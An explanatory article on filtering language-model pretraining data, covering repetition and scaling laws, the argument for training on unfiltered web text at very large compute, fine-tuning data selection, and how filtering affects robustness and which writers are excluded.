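The total can never exceed 60.8 trillion tokens, however long the training lasts. Mohri and colleagues are right that DCLM-Baseline is too small for a trillion-parameter model, even with repetition, but at 20 tokens per parameter the shortfall is only about 10%.

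In practice, the shortfall would probably be larger. Developers often train on more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 39 per parameter. A trillion-parameter model at that ratio would need nearly 40 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, 3.8 trillion distinct tokens suit a model of 190 billion parameters. Muennighoff and colleagues found that the benefit of adding parameters beyond the suitable number shrinks even faster than the benefit of repeating tokens. A developer with a fixed stock of text should therefore use extra compute for more passes before using it for a bigger model. When the researchers tested this, a model with 27% fewer parameters and more passes reached a lower loss than the larger model did with the same compute.

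For many languages the shortage is already severe. Muennighoff and colleagues note that filtering one large web collection leaves only around 100 million tokens each for Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian. Instead of repeating the same text endlessly, developers can add computer code to the training data. This gave up to twice as many effective tokens, even on tests that contained only ordinary language. A looser filter may also help, since filtering improved results mainly on noisy datasets.

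### A threshold that moves with compute

Each repeat pass over good text uses computing power that the developer could use to train on other text. After a model has trained on the encyclopedia entry on honey four times, it may learn more from the parent's misspelt post than from a fifth pass over the entry. The developer should loosen the filter when new, poorer text becomes more useful than another pass over the good text.

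Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, found this crossover in models that learn to match pictures with captions. Their pool held 128 million captioned pictures. A popular filter used an earlier model to keep the 10% whose captions fitted best. After 128 million training examples, counting repeats, the model trained on filtered data scored 7.5 percentage points higher on average over 18 tests than the model trained on the unfiltered pool. Beyond about 450 million examples, the unfiltered pool gave better results. By then the first model had seen each of its pictures about 35 times, compared with between three and four times for the second.

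To find the best threshold for each budget, Goyal and colleagues divided the better part of the pool into tenths by quality score and measured how quickly each tenth reduced the model's errors. They modelled the error after n examples as

error = a × n^b + d

where b is negative, and a larger negative value means faster learning. On a first pass b was −0.18 for the best tenth and −0.10 for the fourth-best. They then assumed that b shrinks towards zero by a constant factor with each repetition. On their estimates, after the fourth pass the best tenth was teaching the model less than the fourth-best tenth would on its first.

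According to these curves, keeping the top 10% of the data gave the best results on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, for training on up to about 100 million examples, or roughly eight passes over that tenth. Keeping the top 20% was better from there to about 350 million examples, or roughly fourteen passes over that fifth, and keeping the top 30% was better beyond that.

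These numbers don't transfer directly to language models. Training on pictures and captions compares each picture with the captions of other pictures, so doubling the pool gives about four times as many comparisons. Goyal and colleagues warn that the crossover might come much later in a larger pool. The direction of the effect should still carry over, because it requires only that good text is scarce and loses value when repeated. Mohri and colleagues argue that with enough compute, it might be best not to filter at all.

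### Ten passes over good text, or one over worse text

Language models appear to tolerate more repetition than those figures suggest if the developer adjusts the training. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared DCLM-Baseline with its source, a version of RefinedWeb about ten times larger. One model trained on the filtered text ten times and the other trained on the larger collection once, so both processed the same number of tokens.

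With ordinary settings, ten passes made the models' scores considerably worse. Models with 12.6 billion parameters, trained on 252 billion tokens in total, averaged 0.550 on 22 tests after one pass over filtered text and 0.489 after ten passes over a tenth as much of it. Fang and colleagues then increased the *weight decay*, a setting that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step and so makes it harder for the model to memorise its text. Doubling it raised the ten-pass score to 0.523, which was better than one pass over RefinedWeb. They suggest increasing weight decay with the square root of the number of passes, although doubling was the best of the three settings in their table at two, five and ten passes.

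If RefinedWeb is ten times the size of DCLM-Baseline, it holds about 38 trillion tokens, and the trillion-parameter model in the example would train on only about half of them. The same amount of training on DCLM-Baseline would take 5.3 passes, well within the ten passes that gave better results in these experiments. The result therefore favours the strict filter, if it still holds at some 6,000 times the compute of the 12.6-billion-parameter runs.

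The stricter dataset may not always be better. Fang and colleagues expect a couple of passes over RefinedWeb to beat a great many over DCLM-Baseline when text is much scarcer than compute. They gave RefinedWeb only one pass, but a developer with plenty of compute could repeat it too. Fang and colleagues also found that repetition did more harm to models trained on fewer tokens per parameter.

Developers can repeat some documents more often than others. Fang and colleagues ranked the documents in DCLM-Baseline by classifier score and by how many copies of each the dataset contained, since widely copied pages tended to be better. They chose 138 billion tokens to train a 7-billion-parameter model. Taking one copy of each of the best documents gave the model an average score of 46.1, compared with 44.4 for a random choice. When they had only 280 billion tokens to choose from, including duplicates,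 it was better to take several copies of the best documents and fewer of the others. This lets a developer keep weaker documents while using less compute on them than on the best ones.

### Poor text as missing text

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add quality to the Chinchilla formula as a single number:

loss = A / N^α + B / (D^β × Q^γ) + E

Q is greater than 0 and at most 1, where 1 means perfectly clean. In the experiments, Q is the share of documents the researchers left undamaged. The exponent γ measures how sensitive the model is to damage. The other terms mean the same as before, so the formula reduces to the original when Q = 1.

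In the formula, lower quality has the same effect as less data. D^β × Q^γ equals (D × Q^(γ/β))^β, so D tokens of quality Q are equivalent to D × Q^(γ/β) clean tokens. That number of clean tokens is the effective amount of data.

To estimate the exponents, Subramanyam and colleagues took samples of 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens from C4. They made several versions of each sample, damaging from none to half of the documents by replacing half the tokens in each damaged document with random ones. They trained a small model for one pass on each version and did this three times, for a total of 63 runs. One of their two fitting methods gave β = 0.395 and γ = 0.389, and the other gave almost the same values.

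In their formula, effective data depends on quality through the exponent γ/β, which is about 0.98 here, so effective data is almost exactly D × Q. They are therefore wrong to infer from the low value of γ that effective data shrinks more slowly than quality. A dataset with half its documents damaged is worth about half as much, as if the damaged documents neither improved the model nor did it lasting harm. Damage reduced the data's value less in a separate experiment on translation, where γ/β was about 0.7 and a half-damaged dataset kept roughly 60% of its value.

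If D × Q correctly measures the effective amount of data, it explains when filtering helps. Suppose a developer has 10 billion tokens, half the documents are damaged, and a perfect filter removes them. Training on the remaining 5 billion clean tokens takes half the compute, but the effective amount of data is unchanged, so the loss is no lower. The loss falls only if she uses the saved compute, for example to train on another 5 billion clean tokens from a larger pool. The fitted formula then predicts a loss about 0.05 lower than for the damaged dataset. At 100 million tokens, the same improvement in quality lowers the predicted loss by about 0.30, because each clean token matters more when there are few of them.

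Replacing words at random only roughly imitates the faults of real web pages. The hoax about honey contains no randomly replaced words, so it would count as completely clean on this measure. The experiments also used only one model size for each task, so they did not test whether the effect of data quality depends on model size.

### Rankings that change with scale

*How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that a dataset that is better than another at one scale isn't always better at other scales. A formula with a single quality number, Q, can't represent this, because if two datasets are the same size and differ only in Q, it always gives the cleaner one the lower loss.

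QualityPajama is a collection of 23 datasets made from Common Crawl. Fourteen were produced by filtering and deduplication, and nine contain text that a language model rewrote, in some cases mixed with the original. Researchers trained over 2,000 models on these datasets, with between 100 million and 8 billion parameters, and fitted a separate scaling law to each dataset. All the constants, including the exponents, differed between datasets. An exponent that makes loss fall faster often came with a larger coefficient, which makes loss start higher. The curves therefore cross, and a dataset that looks best in a small experiment can be worse than another in a large one.

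The best dataset could also depend on whether compute, the number of tokens or model size was fixed. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter depended on the data too. With the compute used to train Llama 3.1, the best ratio differed between datasets by a factor of up to 182.

That last figure is an extrapolation. A model with the study's largest parameter count, 8 billion, and its largest token count, 200 billion, would have used only about one four-thousandth of Llama 3.1's compute. Over that range, a small error in an exponent produces a large error in the prediction. The fitted curves also imply that removing exact duplicates, which left 83% of the data, cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 100. That claim would need a large training run to be convincing. The crossings are easier to believe, since Goyal and colleagues observed one directly. They are a problem for most developers,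 who choose a filter by training small models.

### Filtering before fine-tuning

Computing power is rarely the main constraint in fine-tuning. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on an open model with 7.4 billion parameters, describes training the released version with ten passes over the fine-tuning examples. Developers who filter at this stage are mostly trying to control what the model imitates.

*ZGCM-1* also reports a controlled comparison in which the developers fine-tuned the same pretrained model separately on three versions of one set of examples. The first version received only formatting and basic structural checks. For the second, the developers removed the examples that their quality checks had marked for review or deletion. For the third, they kept only examples that passed the strictest checks of quality, style and demonstrated skills.

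| Test | Minimal checks (2.08 million examples) | Broader set (1.83 million) | Strictest set (1.15 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 72.64 | 71.20 | 71.94 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 74.12 | 77.63 | 75.43 |
| BBH (varied reasoning puzzles) | 58.49 | 65.08 | 68.59 |
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 72.63 | 70.60 | 71.50 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 73.78 | 65.00 | 67.56 |
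| MBPP+ (programming) | 55.03 | 58.36 | 57.94 |
| Mean | 67.78 | 67.98 | 68.83 |

The strictest set has the best mean score with about 45% fewer examples than the first set, and the developers conclude that quality matters more than volume. The individual scores give this conclusion much weaker support. The strictest set scored lower than the broader set on MATH-500 and MBPP+. Compared with the minimally checked set, it scored higher on three tests and lower on three, including 6.22 points lower on HumanEval+.

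Its lead in the mean comes from BBH, where it scored 10.10 points higher than the version with minimal checks. Without BBH, the mean is 69.64 for minimal checks, 68.56 for the broader set and 68.87 for the strictest, so the version with the least filtering has the highest mean. The table gives no margins of error, and a difference of one point in the mean could be due to chance.

An average gives a point on every test the same weight, which few users would accept. Someone who wanted a programming assistant might care a lot about HumanEval+ and very little about reasoning puzzles, though she would still have to explain why the two programming tests moved in opposite directions. Gao had similarly found that the best filter strength in pretraining differed from test to test. The average also leaves out factual consistency, which none of the six tests measures directly, even though the *ZGCM-1*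 developers graded their examples partly on it.

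## The case for training on unfiltered text

If the best filtering threshold loosens as compute grows, it may eventually be best not to filter at all, as Mohri and colleagues argued in May 2026. Their paper's title refers to Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, in which he argues that methods built on human judgement eventually perform worse than simpler ones that make better use of computing power.

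The argument for training on unfiltered text assumes that a large enough model can learn from junk without losing what it learns from useful text, that the text filters discard still carries information, and that very little of that text contradicts the facts a model ought to learn. If all three are true, a developer who can train a big enough model for long enough loses nothing by keeping a page and usually gains something.

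### The pool against five filters

Researchers usually compare filters at a fixed compute budget, but Mohri and colleagues looked for the lowest loss that models could reach by training on each dataset at any budget. They trained models of five sizes, from 15 million to 7 billion parameters, for longer and longer until the loss levelled off or they ran out of compute. Nobody can do this with 240 trillion tokens, so they filtered random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens, which preserved the relative sizes of the filtered and unfiltered text.

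The main comparison used the 670-million-token sample, the three single filters and the two pipelines described earlier. Mohri and colleagues averaged the loss over C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia (a set of machine-written texts). If anything, this test favoured the filters, because C4 and FineWeb-Edu are already filtered and the researchers used only the English part of C4, whereas over 70% of the tokens in the sample fail the English filter.

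However long it trained, the smallest model did worse on the unfiltered sample than on the output of any single filter or the RefinedWeb-style rules. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the filtered datasets did better at first, but after enough training the unfiltered sample gave a lower loss than all five. Larger models reached this point sooner. Mild filtering was not always a good compromise, since text that had passed only the repetition rule was not among the best two datasets at any level of compute.

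DCLM-Baseline was at a disadvantage because its filter left only 14 million tokens, which a large model soon memorises. Mohri and colleagues therefore tried it again with 100 million tokens, more than the RefinedWeb-style rules leave. Training on the whole sample still gave better results once the models were large enough and had trained for long enough. This shows only that the result didn't depend on the filtered set being extremely small, since 100 million tokens is still less than a sixth of the sample. Mohri and colleagues themselves attribute the worse results of filtering to the smaller amount of text it leaves.

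### How a large model keeps junk apart

Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can process bad text with parts of the network that it uses little for good text, while a small model lacks the spare capacity to do this. They prove a version of this for a much simpler model, a linear one of limited *rank*. The rank is the number of separate channels through which the input can affect the output.

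Suppose that each page is a pair of numbers, that the correct output is the same pair, and that 80% of pages are junk. The second number is always zero on useful pages, and the first is always zero on junk pages. The other number on each page has a mean of zero and a variance of 1.

A model with one channel can reproduce the first number or the second, but not both. It minimizes its average squared error by reproducing the second, because junk is more common. It gets every junk page right but outputs zeros for every useful page, so its average error is 0.2. Filtering out the junk would fix this. A model with two channels reproduces both numbers without error, with or without the filter.

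The theorem extends this to any number of tasks. A model with at least one channel per task predicts as well as the noise in the data allows. With too few channels, it fails to learn whatever contributes least to the total, which depends on how common a task is and how large its outputs are. Ordinary training methods find the best solution if there are enough channels.

The proof assumes that inputs from different tasks never overlap, so the model can always tell them apart. The honey spam roughly fits this assumption, because "best raw honey buy cheap honey online" shows what sort of text comes next. The hoax doesn't fit, because it could open with the same sentence as the encyclopedia entry and then give the opposite advice. The theorem also shows only that junk can be harmless, which is not enough to support the full argument.

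To test the idea on language models, Mohri and colleagues invented 10,000 words of three to eight random letters, generated documents by picking from these words at random, and added the documents to the 670-million-token sample. The smallest model did worse with any amount of gibberish. The gap shrank as models grew, and adding gibberish equal to 20% of the sample even improved the results. The researchers suggest that the gibberish may have discouraged memorisation, or that it may have resembled ordinary text, which also consists of short words separated by spaces.

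Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) found in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* that random noise in training data raises a model's loss surprisingly little. They trained 124-million-parameter copies of GPT-2 on 8 billion tokens of web text mixed with random tokens, which imitated pages that a crawler had decoded wrongly. When 5% of the training data was noise, loss on clean text rose by 0.2%. At 20% noise it rose by about 1%, and part of that rise came from training on a smaller amount of clean text.

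Their explanation also depends on gibberish being separate from real text. If the two never begin the same way, a model can learn to predict one without changing its predictions for the other. Ru and colleagues apply this reasoning to multilingual models, for which French is a kind of noise while they learn English. It might also explain why the many foreign-language pages in Mohri and colleagues' experiments did so little harm.

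A small change in loss may accompany a larger change in what a model can do. Ru and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal representations for four tasks, such as judging whether a film review is favourable. When the training data contained random tokens from the whole vocabulary, average accuracy stayed within about 0.1 points of the clean model's 71.2%. When 5% noise came mostly from a narrow band of the vocabulary, accuracy fell to 69.8%, even though the loss rose less. A slightly more flexible classifier removed the difference, so the information was probably still in the model but harder to extract.

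### What a model learns from bad text

The case for keeping harmless text requires that it teach the model something, because otherwise it wastes compute. Mohri and colleagues took web pages from outside their sample, shuffled the words on each page, and added the result to the sample in amounts up to eight times its size. At the largest amount, only a ninth of the training text had its words in order.

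For a model with 330 million parameters, every amount of shuffled text except the largest gave a lower loss than the original sample after about 11 billion tokens of training. With the largest amount, the loss was still improving at 100 billion tokens, and Mohri and colleagues expect it to fall below the original sample's too. Shuffling removes word order, but a shuffled page still shows which words occur together. A shuffled copy of the encyclopedia entry would put "honey" near "infant" and "botulism", although it would no longer show whether infants should eat honey. The parent's misspelt forum post contains far more information than a shuffled page.

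The shuffled pages lost their advantage when the researchers measured loss only on the first token of a document, where no earlier text indicates whether the page is shuffled. Mohri and colleagues consider this unimportant because most uses of a language model involve more than a few tokens. But the result shows that a model can separate bad text from good only when something in the context distinguishes them.

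*Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) provides further evidence that discarded text is useful. The study applies a different filter to web pages ranked just below the top quality band. Models trained on the recovered text had 13.7% lower loss on two programming tests, and 10.9% lower loss on a mathematics test, than models trained on the top band without this second filter. Models trained on text from further down the ranking did almost as well on programming. However, these results are also an argument for choosing a better filter.

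*Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the Marin project sorts text into 200 groups by topic and quality. The team used about 1,000 small training runs to estimate how often to sample from each group. Held calls some low-quality documents "still useful" because much of the text a model is given in use will be messy.

### How much web text is wrong

Mohri and colleagues claim that language models cope well with strange inputs but can learn wrong answers to familiar ones. For example, they expect that enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would teach a model the wrong capital.

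They formalise this by treating a large trained model as a weighted vote. Each training example counts in proportion to its similarity to the question, and the probability of an answer is its share of the total weight. Let P be the share for the right answer before filtering. If a filter keeps a fraction t of the weight for the right answer and a fraction f of the weight for wrong ones, it lowers the loss by

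gain = −log(P + (1 − P) × f / t)

The gain is positive only if f is smaller than t, meaning the filter must remove wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. The invented pool described earlier had 490 correct pages about honey and babies and 10 hoaxes. If all pages count equally, P is 0.98, and a perfect filter would lower the loss by only 0.02. The filter that kept the 90 encyclopedia entries and all 10 hoaxes has t = 0.18 and f = 1, which raises the loss by about 0.085. When nearly all the relevant text is right, a filter can lower the loss only slightly and may raise it by more.

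Mohri and colleagues tested whether web text is mostly right by searching Common Crawl for documents with keywords matching questions from four MMLU subjects. They then used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to classify each document as supporting the correct answer, refuting it, or doing neither. The table gives the average counts.

| MMLU subject | Support | Refute | Related only | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
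| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 13.22 | 7.50 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 10.14 | 17.41 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 11.07 | 13.40 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 14.30 | 11.23 |

Supporting documents outnumber refuting ones by at least 12 to 1, but in the three science subjects, 6 to 8% of the documents that take a side are wrong. Mohri and colleagues describe the study as very brief, and it covers facts that few people have a reason to get wrong. Advice about infant health or investments probably contains more falsehoods. Most documents could also be wrong on individual questions despite these averages. This premise is the weakest of the three, particularly for well-formed falsehoods like the hoax.

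When sources disagree, a developer might do better to keep the disagreement in the data. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) studies this question for classifiers that learn from human labels. Suppose several doctors label each photograph of a mole as malignant or harmless. A developer can train on every label or first clean the data by keeping only the majority label for each photograph.

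Suppose each doctor is right about a certain kind of mole 70% of the time. A classifier trained on all the labels can learn that figure. A majority of eleven doctors would be right about 92% of the time, so a classifier trained on majority votes would be overconfident about what any one doctor would say.

Using all the labels also locates the boundary between malignant and harmless faster, provided the model of the labellers' mistakes is correct. The variance of the estimate then falls in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of labellers, compared with 1/√m for majority votes. Sixteen times as many labellers would divide the variance by 16 using all the labels and by 4 using majority votes. If the model is wrong, perhaps because it treats careful and careless labellers alike, extra labels stop helping the method that uses them all but still help majority voting. *Some Robustness Properties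 of Label Cleaning* (2025), a later theoretical paper, also finds that cleaning can make learning more robust.

Mohri and colleagues see a parallel with their own results. A large model can represent messy data accurately and gains from seeing all of it, while a small model needs the data cleaned first. The parallel is imperfect because the labellers in this theory all apply the same underlying rule and make independent mistakes, which tend to cancel out. When a hundred websites copy one hoax, their mistakes are not independent and do not cancel out.

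### Where the figure of 10³⁰ comes from

Unfiltered text takes longer to outperform filtered text when the pool is larger. For models with 1 billion parameters, Mohri and colleagues report roughly how many passes over the pool unfiltered text needed to beat the best result from the RefinedWeb-style filtering rules. The last two columns are calculated from those numbers.

| Pool size (tokens) | Passes needed | Tokens processed | Compute (FLOPs) |
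|---|---|---|---|
| 670 million | 1 | 670 million | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2 billion | 3 | 6 billion | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10 billion | 10 | 100 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ |

The pool grew 15-fold and the compute about 150-fold. For models with 80 million parameters, unfiltered text overtook filtered text on the smallest pool, but the researchers found no such crossing on the largest. They doubt that crossings occur after much more than 120 passes through the data, because the loss may be rising by then. Larger models need fewer passes to reach a crossing, so a big enough model might still benefit from the whole of Common Crawl.

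To estimate how much compute that would take, Mohri and colleagues needed a realistic balance between model size and training length. They tried two separately: 600 tokens per parameter, following DeepSeek V4, a recent Chinese model, and four passes over the pool, because Muennighoff and colleagues had found that repetition does little harm up to that point. Under each, they estimated the pool size at which unfiltered text would just outperform filtered text for each model size, then fitted a power law relating pool size to compute. Extended to 240 trillion tokens, both laws gave about 10³⁰ FLOPs.

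The required compute, 10³⁰ FLOPs, is 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ that Mohri and colleagues give for current frontier pretraining. They cite a forecast that training runs will reach 10²⁹ FLOPs by 2030, a tenth of what is needed.

The two estimates agree closely, but they describe very different models, which makes the agreement less reassuring. At 600 tokens per parameter, 10³⁰ FLOPs would train a model of about 17 trillion parameters for 42 passes over the pool. With four passes, the same compute would train a model of about 174 trillion parameters on fewer than six tokens per parameter.

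The answer also depends on both laws holding from 10 billion tokens to 240 trillion, a factor of 24,000. An error of 0.2 in the exponent would change the answer by a factor of 7.5 over that range. Some of the data behind the fits are projections, because the researchers stopped some runs before the crossing and estimated where it would occur. The 600-token rule gives the 1-billion-parameter model about 500 billion tokens, five times as many as it needed on the largest pool, so its point in the fit must be extrapolated.

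The estimate of 10³⁰ applies only to the RefinedWeb-style rules, which keep 13% of the pool. A filter that removed only the worst half would leave much more text and might keep its advantage over unfiltered text for longer. Duplicates, which are rare in a small sample, add uncertainty. Mohri and colleagues do not expect duplicates to change their general conclusion, especially as they repeat the data anyway. That seems reasonable for the direction of the effect, but the 10³⁰ estimate depends on how many of the 240 trillion tokens are distinct.

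### Tests with other models and other filters

An independent experiment partly supports the argument. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 80 million active parameters on mixtures of DCLM-Baseline and raw text from the same pool. One pass over raw text gave better results than 32 passes over strictly filtered text, but more filtering was better when the number of passes was equal. They think a moderate filter with moderate repetition would probably work better than either extreme.

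Jha and colleagues also tested *mixture-of-experts* models, in which each token passes through only some of the network's parameters. Many recent large models use this design, but Mohri and colleagues trained only dense models, which use every parameter for every token, and warned that other designs might behave differently. Jha and colleagues found that their smallest dense models could train on the same text about eight times with little harm, while comparable mixture-of-experts models began to perform worse at four. This strengthens the case against filters that leave very little text, but it also makes 42 passes over Common Crawl look less promising.

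Better training methods could reduce the damage from repeating data. With strong *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, mixture-of-experts models did better than dense ones even after more than 64 passes, although no method fully matched training on fresh text. Such methods should help filtered datasets most, because smaller datasets need more passes. They could therefore delay the point at which unfiltered text gives better results.

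Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Advancement or Acceleration?* that when the training data and the target data follow the same distribution, selecting data can help a model learn faster but cannot raise the level it finally reaches. In one experiment, they continued training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. When the target was more pages of the same kind, no selection method was consistently better than using everything. When the target was a collection of mathematical questions and answers, the best method kept 60% of the text and raised the average score on eight mathematics tests from 17.2 to 31.3.

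Most people want a chatbot to produce something different from a random web page. Wang and colleagues say that this kind of mismatch with the training pool makes a lasting improvement from filtering possible but doesn't guarantee it. The test collections that Mohri and colleagues used also differed from their pool, and unfiltered text still gave better results eventually. The mathematics experiment used one fairly small model, so it doesn't show whether the advantage of filtering would last with far more parameters and training.

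Better filters could also make text less scarce. In *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs*, Liang (2026) uses a language model to either convert each web page into training text or discard it, following a written description of useful data. This method produced 13.5 times as many tokens as the DCLM method from the same crawl data. Models with up to 2.9 billion parameters also predicted test text better after training on the resulting text. A filter that keeps this much would be harder to outperform with unfiltered text than any of the five that Mohri and colleagues tried.

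Even an "unfiltered" pool of web text depends on which program extracts the text from each page's code. The Decoder's *Current language model training leaves large parts of the internet* describes a comparison of three such programs, each followed by the same filters. Only 39% of the surviving pages passed the filters with more than one program. Combining the output of all three gave up to 71% more tokens with no drop in test scores, and worked better than loosening the filters on one program's output.

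### What the experiments leave out

Mohri and colleagues mainly measured loss. They also gave the models three multiple-choice tests, on science, physical common sense and social situations, and saw roughly the same trends with much more random variation. They did not fine-tune any of the models, and they acknowledge that later stages of training may require a more careful choice of pretraining text. Their pool of text predates 2023 and probably contains little machine-written text. They expect newer web crawls to contain more, and say it is unclear whether this will do harm.

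Developers still filter their training data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes quality classifiers for English web pages, science and code, although the developers used none on mathematical text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimate that at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the budget of a small experiment, improvements in public datasets between 2019 and 2025 made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for improvements in models. Mohri and colleagues also expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is scarce. On the forecast they cite, no training run before 2030 would have enough compute to make filtering unnecessary for all of Common Crawl.

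## Effects on robustness: unusual inputs, excluded writers and toxic text

Most of the evidence on whether developers should filter training data measures average loss or average accuracy over a set of tests. These averages can improve while a model performs worse on unusual inputs, for some groups of people, or under hostile prompting. A filter can also improve performance in one of these cases and worsen it in another.

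### Inputs unlike the training data

Some early evidence came from CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. Researchers test the robustness of such models with familiar objects in unfamiliar forms, such as sketches or photographs from odd angles. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) found that the choice of training data source affects CLIP's robustness. Choosing a source is a crude kind of filtering, since it accepts or rejects a whole collection at once.

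Longpre and colleagues tested how the choice of training sources affects language models. They started from the Pile, a collection of 22 sources that includes web pages, books, research papers and computer code. They sorted the sources into nine kinds, removed one kind at a time, and trained a model on what was left. They then fine-tuned each model on one set of questions and tested it on 27 sets.

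Removing the Common Crawl pages lowered the average score the most, by 4.8%. It lowered scores on academic questions by 5.9%, whereas removing the academic papers raised those scores by 2.2%. Varied text seems to have prepared the models for specialised questions better than specialised text did. Part of the loss may come from having less text, since Common Crawl was more than a quarter of the data. But quantity can't explain all of the loss, because removing the books, 7% of the data, lowered the average by 2.7%, while removing the code and mathematics, 19% of the data, lowered it by only 0.1%.

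The quality filter in the same study had uneven effects. The table shows how scores differed from those of a model trained on all of C4 as the filter became stricter. The "altered questions" were edited slightly by hand to make them harder, so they test whether a model can handle small departures from familiar inputs. The average also includes three kinds of question not shown in the table.

| Share of C4 kept | Academic | Biomedical | Books | Altered questions | Average |
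|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | +6.4% | +6.1% | −2.2% | +6.1% | +2.5% |
| 84% | −0.3% | +3.7% | −4.0% | +4.9% | +1.0% |
| 73% | +1.0% | +1.8% | −3.5% | +6.8% | +1.2% |
| 46% | +0.8% | +1.7% | −6.7% | +4.2% | +0.7% |

Quality filtering at every strength made the models more robust to altered questions. It made them worse at questions about books, although this result comes from a single test, and mostly better at questions about academic and biomedical text. None of this was easy to predict from the classifier's scores, which are high for books and low for academic and biomedical text.

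Text also goes out of date. Longpre and colleagues trained four models on versions of C4 from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and tested them on news, tweets and scientific papers from different years. Scores fell by about 0.4 points on average for each year between the pretraining text and the test, even after fine-tuning on examples from the same year as the test. They fell faster when the test was newer than the pretraining text, but the 2022 model also did worse than older ones on material from the Obama years. A developer who discards old crawls to keep a model current therefore makes it a little less reliable on older material.

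### Pruning and the worst-served class

Researchers working on image classifiers have studied more directly how discarding data, which they call *pruning*, affects the class that a model identifies least accurately. The developer trains a preliminary model on the whole dataset, uses it to score how useful each picture is, and drops the lowest-scoring pictures. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) compared five such methods with random removal and reported both average accuracy and accuracy on the worst class.

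No method was best everywhere. One method, Dynamic Uncertainty, keeps the pictures on which the preliminary model's confidence in the right answer varied most during training. With one common type of network, it had arguably the best average accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, so anyone comparing only averages would have chosen it. But it also had some of the worst results on the hardest classes. It tended to remove the most pictures from classes that a model trained on all the data already classified poorly, and when it kept only 10% of the pictures, it removed some classes entirely.

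Average accuracy can rise while accuracy on the smaller group falls. Suppose, for example, that a program scores photographs of moles and learns a threshold above which it calls a mole malignant. Harmless moles have a mean score of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Malignant moles vary more, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. At the clinic that uses the program, 80% of moles are harmless.

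The original training set has 1,000 harmless moles and 2,000 malignant ones, and a threshold of −0.33 makes the fewest mistakes on it. A filter then drops half of the malignant moles because they came from a hospital with incomplete records, which has nothing to do with how the moles look. With fewer malignant moles to train on, the best threshold rises to −0.17, so the program calls fewer moles malignant.

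| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless moles classified correctly | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| Malignant moles classified correctly | 90.9% | 87.9% |
| All moles at the clinic | 90.9% | 93.7% |

Among 1,000 moles, the program now raises about 39 false alarms instead of 73, but it misses about 24 malignant moles instead of 18. Overall accuracy rises by nearly three points, so a developer who measured only that would think the filter had worked.

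The two distributions and their error rates come from Vysogorets and colleagues, who used them to work out what a fairer filter would do. (The moles and the clinic are invented.) Write μ₀ and σ₀ for the mean and standard deviation of the easier class, and μ₁ and σ₁ for those of the harder one. The two classes have equal error rates, and the worse-served class does as well as it can, when

threshold = (μ₀σ₁ + μ₁σ₀) / (σ₀ + σ₁)

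With the numbers above, the threshold is (−1 + 0.5) / 1.5, or −0.33. Ordinary training finds it by itself if the sizes of the two classes are in the ratio σ₀ to σ₁, which is 1 to 2 here, so the more variable class needs more examples.

Which examples are removed also matters. One existing method drops the most typical members of each class. This removes more of the easier class, as the formula recommends, but hardly moves the threshold, because it keeps all the examples near the threshold, where mistakes happen. When Vysogorets and colleagues removed as many examples from each class as this method does, but chose them at random, accuracy on the worst class improved. Their own method therefore measures the error rate of each class, keeps more examples from classes with high error rates, and chooses at random within each class. It narrowed the gaps between classes even compared with training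 on all the data, but somewhat reduced average accuracy.

That remedy requires knowing which class each example belongs to. Photographs in a standard dataset are labeled by class, but web pages seldom come with information about the writer's dialect, income or country. A developer who wanted to keep more text by badly served writers would therefore first need a way to identify it.

### Whose writing the filters remove

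Many people, like the parent who wrote "dont give hunny to a baby", don't write like an encyclopedia. Some write in a hurry, some write a regional variety of English, and some learned English late. If filters remove most of their writing, a model has few examples of it to learn from and might understand their questions less well.

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) examined a widely used quality filter of the kind OpenAI built for GPT-3. It argues that every such filter contains a *language ideology*, a set of beliefs about whose use of a language is proper, and that developers rarely acknowledge this. It also argues that a reference set drawn from the web favours text by a narrow and powerful part of society. *AboutMe* (2024) used website owners' descriptions of themselves to address the shortage of information about writers. One of its conclusions, as Stranisci and Hardmeier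 summarise it in *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2026), is that language filters can exclude people who write non-standard English.

Stranisci and Hardmeier studied filters meant to reduce harm. They reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers had become less open about how they filter. For ten of the models they list, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, the developers described no filter for harmful text. For several others, the developers said only that they had applied their own safety policies.

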